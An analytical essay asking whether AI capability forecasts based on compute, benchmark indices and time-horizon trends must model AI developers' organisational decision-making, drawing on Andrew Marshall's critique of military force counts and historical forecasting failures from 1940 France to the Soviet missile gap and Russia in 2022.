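# Whether AI capability forecasts must model the organisations that develop AI systems

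## What AI capability forecasts count, and the argument that they must model organisations

AI capability forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do at some future date. Officials, investors and the companies that build the systems plan around these estimates. Some forecasters survey researchers or run prediction markets. Others fit a trend to past measurements, such as the computing power used in training or scores on a standard test, and extend it into the future. These trend-based forecasts do not model who decides what the computing power is used for.

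An old objection to forecasting this way comes from military planning. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, argued that lists of troops and weapons do not measure what an army can do, and that forecasting more than about four to five years ahead requires understanding how military organisations make decisions. Applied to AI, this argument would require forecasters to model the companies and research groups that develop AI systems, as well as their chips and test scores. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which quantity the forecaster extrapolates and what the forecast is about.

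### The quantities that forecasts extrapolate

"Compute" is the field's word for computing work, or for the hardware that does it. Forecasters measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them while the model processes text in small pieces known as tokens. Each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes a prediction, and about 4 more when the training procedure works backwards from the error. Training compute therefore comes, by the approximation in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), to roughly

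6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same compute could train a model half the size on twice the text, so a parameter count is a poor forecast by itself. It is more useful as one factor in a projection of training compute.

To get from compute to capability, some forecasters use a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates compute to a model's error rate. Others estimate how much compute a given capability would require and project when current trends will reach that amount. The research institute Epoch AI released a model of the second type, the Direct Approach, in 2023. It forecasts the arrival of "transformative" AI, usually taken to mean AI that brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's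 default settings gave a median arrival year of 2036, but that those defaults extend historical trends and are not the considered view of Epoch's staff.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Past studies summarised in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, found that the raw compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. A FLOP today therefore yields more capability than a FLOP two years ago, and forecasters multiply raw compute by that gain. A well-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's review of his predictions, he added half an order of magnitude (about threefold) per year for compute, another half for algorithms, and a further amount for techniques that get more out of an existing model. The total came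 to about five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027, which he interpreted as another jump in capability like the one that led up to GPT-4.

However, effective compute can't be counted directly, as chips can. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate how much capability rises with raw compute within a family of similar models, and attribute any further rise over time to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which of three model families they use. A large part of effective compute is therefore inferred from performance, with wide error.

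A benchmark measures performance directly, using a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule. A forecaster can extend a model series' scores along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, but the curve is useful only briefly. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before the best models come close to the maximum score.

Combined indices get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rests on the method of Ho and colleagues. They suppose that a model's score on a benchmark follows

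score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness with which scores climb on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. From 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, a fitting procedure finds all the values together, and because many models sat several of the same tests, a 2023 model and a 2025 model can stand on one scale even if they never shared a benchmark. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports, and its published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

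The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended that rate in a straight line for three years, to October 2028. They estimated that a model could then manage tasks 17 weeks long, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even with a smooth trend, the top of that range is more than ten times the bottom.

That translation uses a different measure, the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from a second to many hours, set AI models the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues,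 most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, extrapolated this trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter and grew at nearly the same pace, which implies that models would reach any given milestone some thirteen to seventeen months later at that standard.

### What the forecast is about

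Forecasters often extrapolate a trend to a date without specifying what event the date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is used in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on society. For a question about developers, it helps to use a slightly different division into four forecast targets.

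- **The best system anywhere.** This includes models that a laboratory has built and not released. Outsiders usually cannot test them.
- **The best released system.** Most published trends describe this. Kwa and colleagues plot each model against the day its developer announced it, and Ho and colleagues pick out the models that led the field at release.
- **The capability of one named laboratory.** A forecast may ask whether a particular company will have a certain system by a certain year, or whether it will be ahead of its rivals.
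- **What users can do with a system in practice.** Price, access, the software around the model and the nature of the work all enter here.

Using a trend in one of these targets to forecast another requires further assumptions. A forecaster who uses a trend in releases to estimate the best system anywhere must make an assumption about how long companies hold models back, which is the companies' own decision. A forecaster also cannot infer much about individual companies from a good forecast for the industry. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, less than five months of progress at the rate they measured, so the industry trend line could be accurate even if the leading company changed repeatedly.

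Practical use is further away still. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on their own organisation's software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to do the same work, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer three to twelve minutes, so an employer reading about "one-hour tasks" needs to know who was timed.

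### Where the developer comes in

The simplest approach leaves the developer out. Kwa and colleagues regress the time horizon on the release date, and the index forecast does the same with capability scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their "naive" forecast ignores whatever drives the trend, and that slower growth in compute, or AI systems that speed up AI research, could change it.

Other forecasters mention the developer but assume how it will behave. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue on their present course. This means assuming that companies will keep spending, and on much the same things. Stating the assumption lets readers dispute it but doesn't help them judge when it will stop being true.

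A third approach replaces the developer with a planner. GATE contains equations for how money becomes chips, research and effective compute. A "benevolent social planner" chooses how much to spend and how to divide the compute between training new systems and running existing ones, so as to maximise the present value of consumption for a representative household. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, which is a fair reason in a model of the whole economy, but it means that the model contains no laboratories. Users can switch on a short-sighted planner who undervalues research, or one who is unsure how much work a given amount of compute will automate, but the model still has only one planner with one goal.

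An organisational model would include the developer's budgets, routines, internal bargaining and multiple objectives in the forecast. Marshall called the military version an "adaptively rational, multiple-objective process", in which the organisation adjusts step by step from its current position and its parts pursue different goals. None of the forecasts above tries to model an AI company this way.

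### The argument in five premises

The case that forecasters must take that last approach rests on five claims.

1. Counts do not fix capability: developers with equal counts can end up with unequal systems.
2. Much of the gap comes from developers' choices.
3. Those choices cannot be deduced from one goal and a budget.
4. Their effects survive in the industry-wide total.
5. Modelling them makes forecasts more accurate.

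Premise 1 is easiest to accept for inputs. Sarma and colleagues note that input levels "do not uniquely determine capability", and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), an earlier work on compute thresholds in regulation, points to training methods that reach better accuracy with fewer parameters and fewer FLOP. It adds that most well-known commercial models have no published FLOP figure, so the count is often an estimate. *GATE*, however, holds that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software. These claims are compatible, because a count may predict the field's average well even if individual developers differ widely from it. The software adjustment also captures much of what developers did with their compute, which is the point in dispute.

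The premise means something different for test scores. A score is already a result, so the gap is between performance on the test and performance in real work. Epoch AI itself warns that the index overrates models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

The hard part of premise 2 is distinguishing a company's choices from discoveries that others would soon have made. In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If any competent laboratory would have found the technique within months, knowing about the laboratories would have added little to a forecast. But if the technique depended on one company's willingness to fund uncertain research, a forecaster needed to know about that company. The capability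 data alone are not enough to tell which was the case.

Someone could grant all this and still reject premise 3, on the view that a planner model can predict a laboratory's choices well enough from its budget and aim. Competition makes this view more plausible, since a laboratory that strays far from what customers and investors reward may not keep its budget for long. Only evidence about how these companies actually make decisions can show whether this view is right.

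Premise 4 matters because the frontier is set by whichever laboratory has the best system. If one laboratory misjudges and a rival moves ahead, the mistake may barely affect the record of best systems. Errors and changes of direction do affect it when many laboratories share them, as do decisions by a laboratory far ahead of the rest. The narrow spread among the top ten models suggests that many differences between laboratories' decisions cancel out, though the rapid turn to reasoning models suggests that some effects do not.

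Premise 5 could fail even if all four of these hold. Outsiders see little of a company's internal budgets, and a detailed model with badly estimated parts can do worse than a straight line extended from past data. Straight-line forecasts have done respectably so far. Ho and colleagues tested one starting in September 2024, which they chose as the most unfavourable date because reasoning models were about to arrive, and found that it would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But one year is a short test, and it falls well within the period in which Marshall expected existing commitments to keep a forecast reasonably accurate anyway.

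The claim that capability forecasts must model organisations depends on all five premises. Without premise 3, a planner model would be enough, and without premise 4, a trend line would be enough for the industry as a whole. The weaker claim that an organisational model would help with some questions requires less. A forecast about one named laboratory does not need premise 4, because it does not add up several laboratories' decisions, which could cancel out. Conditional forecasts, which predict what follows if somebody takes a stated decision, also relax premise 5. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this form, for instance on how capability would develop under different investment scenarios. Suppose a leading company halts its largest training run for six months. A model of the company might predict next year's index score no better than a straight trend line does, but it would still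 be useful because it can include the halt as an input and the trend line cannot.

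## What counts of military forces predicted, and what happened

Marshall began his 1966 paper by asking what "military power" means. He argued that a country has it only relative to a particular opponent in a particular kind of war. He found the common claim that American forces were more powerful than in 1960 unclear, because other countries had also armed since then. A list of forces also leaves out geography. The distance from each side's bases and the supplies that the roads and railways can carry strongly affect who wins. He therefore called tabulating forces "an evasion of the problem".

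He even doubted that power is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Suppose A's tanks can overrun its neighbour B, B's submarines can starve the island of C, and C's bombers can destroy A's few oil refineries while A can't strike back. Each country then beats one of the others, so no ranking of the three makes sense, and giving each country a single score would hide this.

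Marshall's example of the standard method was the yearly survey by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which listed each country's population, defence budget, divisions, ships, bombers and missiles. He thought the survey was very useful. It left readers to judge the military balance themselves, but readers of such numbers tend to assume that equal forces have equal power.

He knew of two better methods. One was to map how far from home each side could supply a given number of units. Such maps of Asia showed that American and Chinese capacity were equal along a line well inside the continent, contrary to what many people supposed. The other was to work out the results of several possible wars for each design of American forces, then weigh those results by likelihood and importance. He objected that even these calculations usually assumed both sides would fight with equal skill,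 whereas real wars are full of human error, misguided doctrine and stodgy planning.

### How often the larger force won

There is a mathematical reason to expect numbers to matter a lot. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which both sides fire long-range weapons at each other, a model that Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, sets out and then tests against history. Let B be the number of Blue soldiers and R the number of Red ones. Each Red soldier puts ρ Blue soldiers out of action per unit of time, and each Blue soldier does the same to β Red ones:

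dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

The two forces are equally strong when βB² = ρR². Because troop numbers are squared, a force half the size of its opponent needs soldiers four times as effective to match it. If both sides are 5% effective, 1,000 soldiers wipe out 500 and lose about 145 of their own.

Most battles don't follow these equations. Watts, who served on Marshall's staff at the Pentagon and shares his scepticism, takes his evidence mainly from two studies by the analyst Robert McQuie. The first, from 1987, covered 80 defeats in the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the defeated attackers gave up before losing 4% of their troops, and half of the defeated defenders gave up before losing 8%. Enemy manoeuvre, such as getting round a flank or breaking through the line, accounted for 64% of the defeats for which McQuie could identify a cause. Losses from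 enemy fire, which determine the outcome in Lanchester's model, accounted for 12%.

McQuie's second study, from 1993, compared force ratios with results in 571 battles fought since 1600. Defenders won 45% of the battles in which they had the larger force, and they still won 36% when attackers outnumbered them by between 3.5 and 4 to 1. Numbers had a strong effect only when attackers had an advantage of at least 4.6 to 1, in which case defenders won 17% of the battles.

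These figures probably understate how much extra troops help. Commanders choose when to attack, and one who attacks a larger force usually has some reason for confidence, such as surprise or better-trained soldiers. Commanders rarely launch hopeless attacks, so few appear in the data. McQuie's results show that a count is a weak guide to the outcomes of battles that commanders decide to fight, but not that a given commander would do as well with fewer soldiers.

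In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle asked the same question about whole wars. He found that standard measures of material strength, such as economic output, population and the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars about as well as coin tosses. States also choose their wars, so the same caution applies to this result.

Biddle's explanation is what he calls force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. By the early twentieth century, firepower had become so lethal that soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups died quickly. During the First World War, some armies learned to survive it by using cover, spreading out and advancing in small groups while other soldiers fired to keep the enemy under cover. Their commanders also held reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the modern system.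 They demand a great deal of training and initiative from junior leaders, so many armies never master them. On his account, a numerical advantage can be decisive or almost worthless, depending on whether each side has mastered these methods.

Biddle tested this mechanism on battles whose outcomes the material balance would not have predicted. In March 1918 German troops broke through the British front, although they lacked the advantage in numbers or weapons that a breakthrough seemed to require. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, and a deep German defence stopped them. Biddle chose these battles because they were hard for rival theories to explain, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is common.

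### France in 1940

Marshall's own historical example was the German attack in the west in 1940. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* counts about 135 German divisions against 151 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones. Germany had some 2,400 tanks to the Allies' 4,200, and about 7,400 artillery pieces to their 14,000. Its one clear advantage was in aircraft ready for action at the front. If tanks alone had decided the campaign, and Lanchester's equations had held, German tanks would have had to be about three times as effective as Allied ones to match them. The attack began on 10 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

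Errors in counting explain little of this surprise, since even an exact count would have suggested a long struggle. The Allies' main mistake was about German intentions. They expected the heaviest attack to come through central Belgium and sent their best mobile forces there, but the German armoured divisions came further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and crossed the river Meuse around Sedan. Even a perfectly rational commander might have made this mistake.

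Organisation had more to do with what happened next. French doctrine favoured carefully prepared battles under central control, and French headquarters took so long to gather reserves and issue orders that the counter-attacks came too late to close the gap. According to the historian Ernest May in *Strange Victory* (2000), some German officers had counted on this slowness. In war games the previous winter, the intelligence officer Ulrich Liss played the Allied side and moved as slowly as he believed French and British headquarters would. The games helped persuade the German high command that the Ardennes plan could work.

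Liss correctly forecast an army's behaviour from how it usually made decisions, which is roughly what Marshall later asked for. However, he was forecasting events over days and weeks, for an army that his service had studied for years. His success is therefore weak evidence that anyone could do the same for an opponent's forces five or ten years ahead.

### Russia in 2022

In February 2022 most Western specialists expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's army quickly. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviewed 181 pieces of research and commentary, most of them think-tank reports and articles in major media. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion, and they largely agreed that Russia could strike a devastating blow within hours, surround or seize Kyiv within days and win the conventional war within weeks.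 Two weeks before the invasion, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

Instead, the Russian air force failed to suppress Ukraine's air defences, and Russian units outran their supplies. Ukrainian troops forced the Russians to retreat from Kyiv within weeks, and later from much of the area around Kharkiv and from the city of Kherson.

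The published counts had heavily favoured Russia. In a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, the historian Hew Strachan lists 900,000 active Russian troops against 209,000 Ukrainian, and 1,857 combat aircraft against 160. He blames part of the error on *The Military Balance*, the present-day version of the survey that Marshall discussed. He argues that because its figures are exact, they overshadow morale, will and intent, which nobody can count.

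But analysts also used the wrong count. Russia's force on the border numbered about 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's active troops, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Russia's initial advantage in artillery was only slightly more than 2 to 1, according to a report on The Republic of Agora (2022) about lessons for the British forces. The report credits the massed fire of two Ukrainian artillery brigades with blunting the attack on Kyiv. By a traditional rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Strachan considers the rule misleading, but anyone who had applied it to the troops at the border would have doubted a quick Russian victory.

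American intelligence correctly announced in advance that Russia intended to invade, but many commentators misjudged how it intended to fight. They expected Russia to seek rapid dominance through overwhelming air and missile strikes at the outset, as the United States had done in Iraq in 2003. Strachan calls this mirror-imaging, because they attributed American methods to Russia. According to an article published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), the Russian plan also contradicted the army's own doctrine, exercises and past operations, and had no single overall commander.

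Specialists had studied the Russian army as an organisation. Cohen and O'Brien found that they discussed at length the reforms after 2008, the shift from conscripts to professional soldiers, new battalion-sized combat groups, sophisticated doctrine and combat experience in Syria. Analysts took the large exercises of 2017 and 2021 as proof of ability, even though the scripts put few obstacles in the army's way. They wrote little about logistics, and hardly mentioned corruption except to say that the army had brought it under control. An article in *The Economist* presented the army as transformed, while also reporting that Russian prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption in one year, over thefts of about $90 million.

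Their neglect of Ukraine had its own organisational cause. British officers had trained Ukrainian troops for years and sent home reports on them. Strachan says that officials in London filed these reports separately as a record of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

Marshall's advice to study the organisation would therefore not have been enough. The analysts had an account of the organisation, but they drew it largely from reform plans, doctrine and staged exercises, which describe how an army is supposed to work. As a result, it was wrong in the same direction as the counts. An army's actual behaviour is harder to observe, and CNAS notes that Russian subordinates were also falsifying their reports.

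Some defence analysts reject O'Brien's criticism. He had compared the failure to see Russian weakness with misjudgements of France before 1940. A reply in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, objects that Russia's departure from its own doctrine weakens the comparison. The objection is serious because, if the political leadership imposed a plan that the army would not have written, even a good model of the army would have forecast the wrong war. The forecaster would also have needed a model of the Kremlin. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) warned within weeks against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian power from the failed invasion.

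Later fighting supports that warning. Kofman writes in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024) that Russian forces were more flexible and effective when they defended in 2023, though their habit of counter-attacking aggressively led to heavy losses. The same army performed differently in a different contingency, as we would expect from Marshall's definition of power. Strachan also accepts that some of the pre-war predictions looked better by 2024.

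### Counting divisions in Cold War Europe

NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought in central Europe, so no battle showed which count was right. The comparison depended heavily on the unit that analysts counted. Luttwak (1976), in *The Missing Dimension of U.S. Defense Policy*, compared the 16 active divisions planned for the US Army with 168 Soviet ones, a ratio of more than 10 to 1. But American divisions were much larger. The US Army could have formed about 78 Soviet-style divisions with the same number of people, which would have cut the ratio to 2.15 to 1. The Soviet army also kept only about a third of its divisions continuously at full strength.

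Alain Enthoven, an economist who advised Defence Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s, had instead compared the two alliances by men, tanks and guns. An interview with him, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, describes them as roughly equal. Luttwak held that the Soviet Union had far more tanks, though he thought comparing tank numbers alone was a poor guide when one side intends to defend. He found that Western perceptions of the balance still followed the number of divisions, the least meaningful of these measures.

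According to Enthoven, the enemy's strength was exaggerated because armed services are used to counting units, many people think it safest to overestimate an enemy, and some see that a larger enemy helps to justify a larger budget. He thought the exaggeration backfired, because governments that believed NATO was hopelessly outnumbered saw no point in strengthening its conventional forces.

Organisational habits also affect how many weapons there are to count. The United States withdrew older missiles once they fell below its standards, including 54 Titan I and 126 Atlas missiles, while the Soviet Union kept nearly everything it could still describe as serviceable. Luttwak argues that these policies helped give the Soviet Union its lead in intercontinental missiles by 1972, when the two countries signed their first arms-limitation agreements.

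In the 1970s the US Army tried to improve on raw totals by weighting them. It scored each weapon against a reference model of the same type, multiplied the number of weapons by that score and by a weight for the type, and added up the results. A panel of experts supplied the weights and the scores that nobody could measure. In an example that Watts reproduces, tanks have a weight of 94 and small arms 4, and a notional American division scores 122,696.

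By this measure, the Warsaw Pact's advantage in ground forces in central Europe grew from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The figure left out air power, in which both sides had come to believe NATO was well ahead. Marshall, by then in charge of long-range assessments at the Pentagon, wrote in 1986 that such measures helped analysts follow long-term trends but clearly failed to predict the results of military operations. A weighted total can show whether a force is growing but not what the growth will achieve, because the experts set the value of each weapon before anyone knows how an army will use it.

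### Forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles

Forecasting an arsenal that does not exist yet is harder, because someone still has to decide to build it. American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces were badly wrong twice in the 1950s, and again in the opposite direction in the 1960s. The official forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the agreed assessments of the US intelligence agencies and also recorded dissent.

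| Estimate | What it projected | What analysts later found |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 and 1956, heavy bombers | Roughly 500 to 800 by about 1960, depending on the estimate | Fewer than 200 |
| August 1958, intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About four operational launchers in 1961, and a few dozen in late 1962 |
| February 1960, intercontinental missiles | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | About four operational launchers |
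| September 1961, intercontinental missiles | 10 to 25 launchers at that date | Still too high, though far closer |

Alarm about Soviet bombers grew after an air display near Moscow in July 1955, where Western observers counted 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers. The Soviet air force had apparently flown some aircraft past more than once. The miscount explains only part of the error in the forecasts, because forecasters also had to estimate how many more bombers the Soviet Union would build. They based those estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce, and they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a bomber fleet like the American one.

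That assumption about intentions was wrong. The Bison lacked the range to attack the United States and return without refuelling, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon favoured missiles. The estimators' assumption resembles a pattern that Marshall believed was common in military planning, in which each side answers the other's bombers with its own because working out what it needs is harder. Applying that pattern here would have produced a bad forecast, so a plausible rule about organisations can still lead to error.

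The missile forecasts followed a similar course. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October, and Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. American agencies had very few pictures of possible missile sites. They estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard, and many readers took the figure as a forecast of how many it would build.

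The agencies also reached different estimates from largely the same evidence. In August 1960 the air force, which would operate most of America's own missiles, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. The army and navy expected about 50. All three services were far too high, but their interests in the budget would lead one to expect the air force's estimate to be higher. To use the estimates well, a reader needed to understand the American organisations that produced them as well as the Soviet ones they described.

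The first Soviet intercontinental missile took hours to prepare for launch and needed enormous launch sites that an enemy could easily find. So Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for better designs, while they built hundreds of medium-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. The forecasters had assumed that the Soviet Union would race to threaten American territory as soon as possible.

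It is less clear whether this was also an error about organisational behaviour. The emphasis on Europe could reflect the habits of armed forces that had always prepared for war there, but a single rational planner might also have declined to spend heavily on a bad missile. The missile gap is good evidence that a forecaster needs to know what the other side will choose to do with its factories, but weak evidence that the choice came from bargaining inside a bureaucracy.

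### Whether better reconnaissance was enough

One reply to Marshall is that satellite photographs ended the missile gap, and nobody needed a theory of how Soviet ministries made decisions. American U-2 aircraft had photographed Soviet airfields from 1956 and helped lower the bomber estimates, but they covered too little territory to settle the question of missiles. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona reconnaissance satellites, and over the following year the pictures covered most of the areas where large missile sites could be. In September 1961 the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers.

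The reply is right about the size of the force in 1961. Marshall treated an opponent's current forces as a traditional intelligence problem, which agencies solve by finding out more. His argument was about the later years of a forecast, which depend mostly on decisions nobody has made yet. The decade after Corona was a fair test of his argument, because American agencies could now count Soviet missile silos well.

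In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a former colleague of Marshall's at RAND, examined that decade's forecasts in two articles for *Foreign Policy*. He took the ranges that American defence secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards for future numbers of Soviet missiles and bombers, and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The actual number was above the middle of the range in 49 of 51 comparisons, and above the top of the range in 42.

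A mistaken view of Soviet intentions is the more likely cause of such a consistent shortfall, which bad counts cannot explain. McNamara said in 1965 that the Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer competing. According to official American figures, the Soviet Union then increased its intercontinental missile launchers from about 250 in mid-1966 to 570 a year later and 900 by September 1968.

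A simple extrapolation would have been too high. A straight line from the first of these figures to the last gives about 2,000 launchers by the time of the 1972 agreement, nearly a quarter more than the Soviet total of 1,618, which included launchers under construction. Anyone could have drawn this line in 1968, and it would at least have corrected the official tendency to forecast too low, but a forecaster in 1965 had much less growth to extrapolate.

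An organisational model could have predicted that Soviet missile production would continue once it had started, because by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had a separate missile service, with factories and design bureaus that depended on its orders. But a unified leadership that wanted to match the United States after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would also have built a large force. Wohlstetter's figures refute one belief about Soviet aims but are consistent with both explanations. His series also starts just after the belief in a missile gap collapsed, when forecasters had been embarrassed by overestimates and had a reason to estimate low.

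Planners also dealt with this uncertainty by shortening the time they would need to respond. Enthoven recalls in the American Heritage interview that McNamara paid for an extra Minuteman missile factory in the early 1960s. The Pentagon expected never to use it, but wanted it in case the Soviet force turned out much larger than forecast. The factory cost far less than building the additional missiles at once. Planners who can react quickly don't need to forecast the distant future as accurately.

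### Where numbers predicted well

Counts of forces have predicted battles well when one side had little room for clever tactics. The analyst J. H. Engel found in 1954 that Lanchester's equations fitted the battle of Iwo Jima reasonably well, as Watts reports. The Japanese garrison on the small island could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, so the fighting came close to the contest of attrition that the equations describe. McQuie's lopsided battles are similar, because an attacker with an advantage of five or ten to one usually has enough troops left to win even if it is badly led.

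In 1977 the US military ran mock air battles over Nevada, with one to four fighters on each side. In the short run, the numbers of aircraft explained only about 10 to 20% of the variation in results, and most of the rest depended on what the pilots did. Over many battles the numbers still mattered, because pilots made foolish mistakes about as often as brilliant moves, and the two cancelled out. This is a reason to trust a count more when forecasting an average over many independent contests than when forecasting a single one. An error that everyone on one side shares, such as a bad doctrine, would not cancel out.

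Long wars give the side with the larger economy time to recover from early defeats. The coalition with greater resources won both world wars, although Strachan points out that the winners were in serious trouble in 1916 and 1941. A forecaster comparing resources would have picked the winner only by including the right countries. In the summer of 1940 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was at war with Germany, and a forecaster who left them out would have had little reason to expect a German defeat.

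The reliable forecasts of future forces were mostly short-range. Marshall accepted that armed forces change slowly, because most of each year's budget goes to existing programmes that are hard to alter. New Soviet missile silos took well over a year to build, so once satellites could photograph the construction, analysts could predict the near-term number of operational launchers with some confidence. The photographs did not help them predict silos that the Soviet Union had not yet ordered, which made up more of the force the further ahead they forecast.

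## Why military organisations do not decide like a single planner

To forecast weapons the Soviet Union had not yet ordered, analysts usually imagined its government as one person with a plan. They worked out what this person wanted and deduced which weapons he would buy. In the last part of his 1966 paper, Marshall argued that this method failed even on past choices, where analysts could check the answers.

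### What Marshall and Loftus found in the Soviet record

Marshall had studied Soviet forces at RAND with Joseph Loftus, a former air force intelligence analyst. They hoped to find habits in a country's military history that would persist, such as a stable division of the budget between services, a typical interval before a weapon is retired, defects that nobody fixes, or regular reactions to new American weapons. A forecaster who knew such habits could project an opponent's forces without seeing its secret plans.

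In July 1963 they reported on how Soviet forces had developed between 1946 and 1961. According to *Casting Net Assessment*, Schutte's (2015) biography of Marshall up to the early 1970s, they concluded that decisions made throughout a bureaucracy had shaped the forces, and that no small group at the top had designed them. Marshall added in his 1966 paper that explanations deduced from Soviet doctrine did not even roughly fit the record.

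Marshall used "doctrine" to mean the official view of how to fight a future war. Analysts inferred Soviet doctrine from military journals and assumed that it had shaped the forces. Marshall compared when new ideas appeared in the journals with when the forces changed. In Stalin's last years the journals contained hardly any new ideas, yet almost all the revolutionary programmes began then, including atomic weapons, missiles and the new emphasis on air defence. In the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, officers debated strategy at length, but the forces barely changed.

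The comparison is weaker than Marshall made it sound. Weapons take years to develop, so a debate in 1955 might not affect the forces until the 1960s. The forces also changed most when Stalin had the most control, which fits poorly with a theory that stresses bargaining between services. Marshall's evidence shows that published doctrine was a poor guide to Soviet forces, but Stalin may well have had an unpublished plan.

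Marshall also disliked how analysts read the later debates. When a Soviet tank marshal of the 1960s objected to favouring rockets over conventional forces, they classed him as a conservative. Marshall thought it more important that he spoke for the tank forces, which stood to lose money. If he was speaking for his branch, his successor would probably say much the same, so his retirement would be less likely to change the debate than if he had been giving a personal opinion.

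Schutte lists four propositions about Soviet forces that Marshall had developed by the late 1960s:

- The interests and habits of individual parts of the military strongly influence a country's forces.
- Soviet secrecy makes this influence stronger than in Western countries, because little information flows between offices.
- Parts of the Soviet military try to keep their shares of the budget, and mostly succeed.
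- The mechanics of budgeting have a large effect on which forces emerge.

Only the claim about budget shares lets a forecaster predict a number. If the rocket forces received a fifth of the budget last year, they should receive about a fifth next year. But someone who knew nothing about Soviet officials would make nearly the same forecast by drawing a straight line through past spending.

### Three limits on rational choice

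Marshall contrasted his "adaptively rational, multiple-objective process" with an "omnisciently rational, single-objective" one. An omniscient planner knows every option and its consequences, and picks the one that best serves a single purpose. An adaptive organisation notices a problem, tries a change close to what it already does, and keeps it if the results are good enough. It also has several objectives and no agreed way to trade them off. For example, a navy may want to deter war, keep its shipyards busy and offer its officers good careers.

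From studies of business firms, Marshall took three limits on how rational a large organisation's decisions can be.

Military leaders choose from a short list of options that lower offices have prepared, so their decision can't be better than the best option on it. The order of the list also matters, because leaders may accept the first satisfactory option. A forecaster would therefore want to know which office writes the list.

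**Organisations avoid uncertainty.** Marshall expected armed forces to do this more than firms, because war is much more uncertain than business. Matching the enemy's forces spares officers the difficult calculations and frees them to deal with peacetime problems they can control, such as keeping experienced people when budgets shrink.

Marshall saw the same habit in arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates thought ground troop movements in central Europe would be the warning of an attack. Each side could have offered inspections of the forces the other feared. Marshall thought nobody proposed this because the negotiators assumed an agreement had to treat both sides symmetrically. The Soviet government would probably have refused to open its missile sites, but the West had little to lose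 by making the offer.

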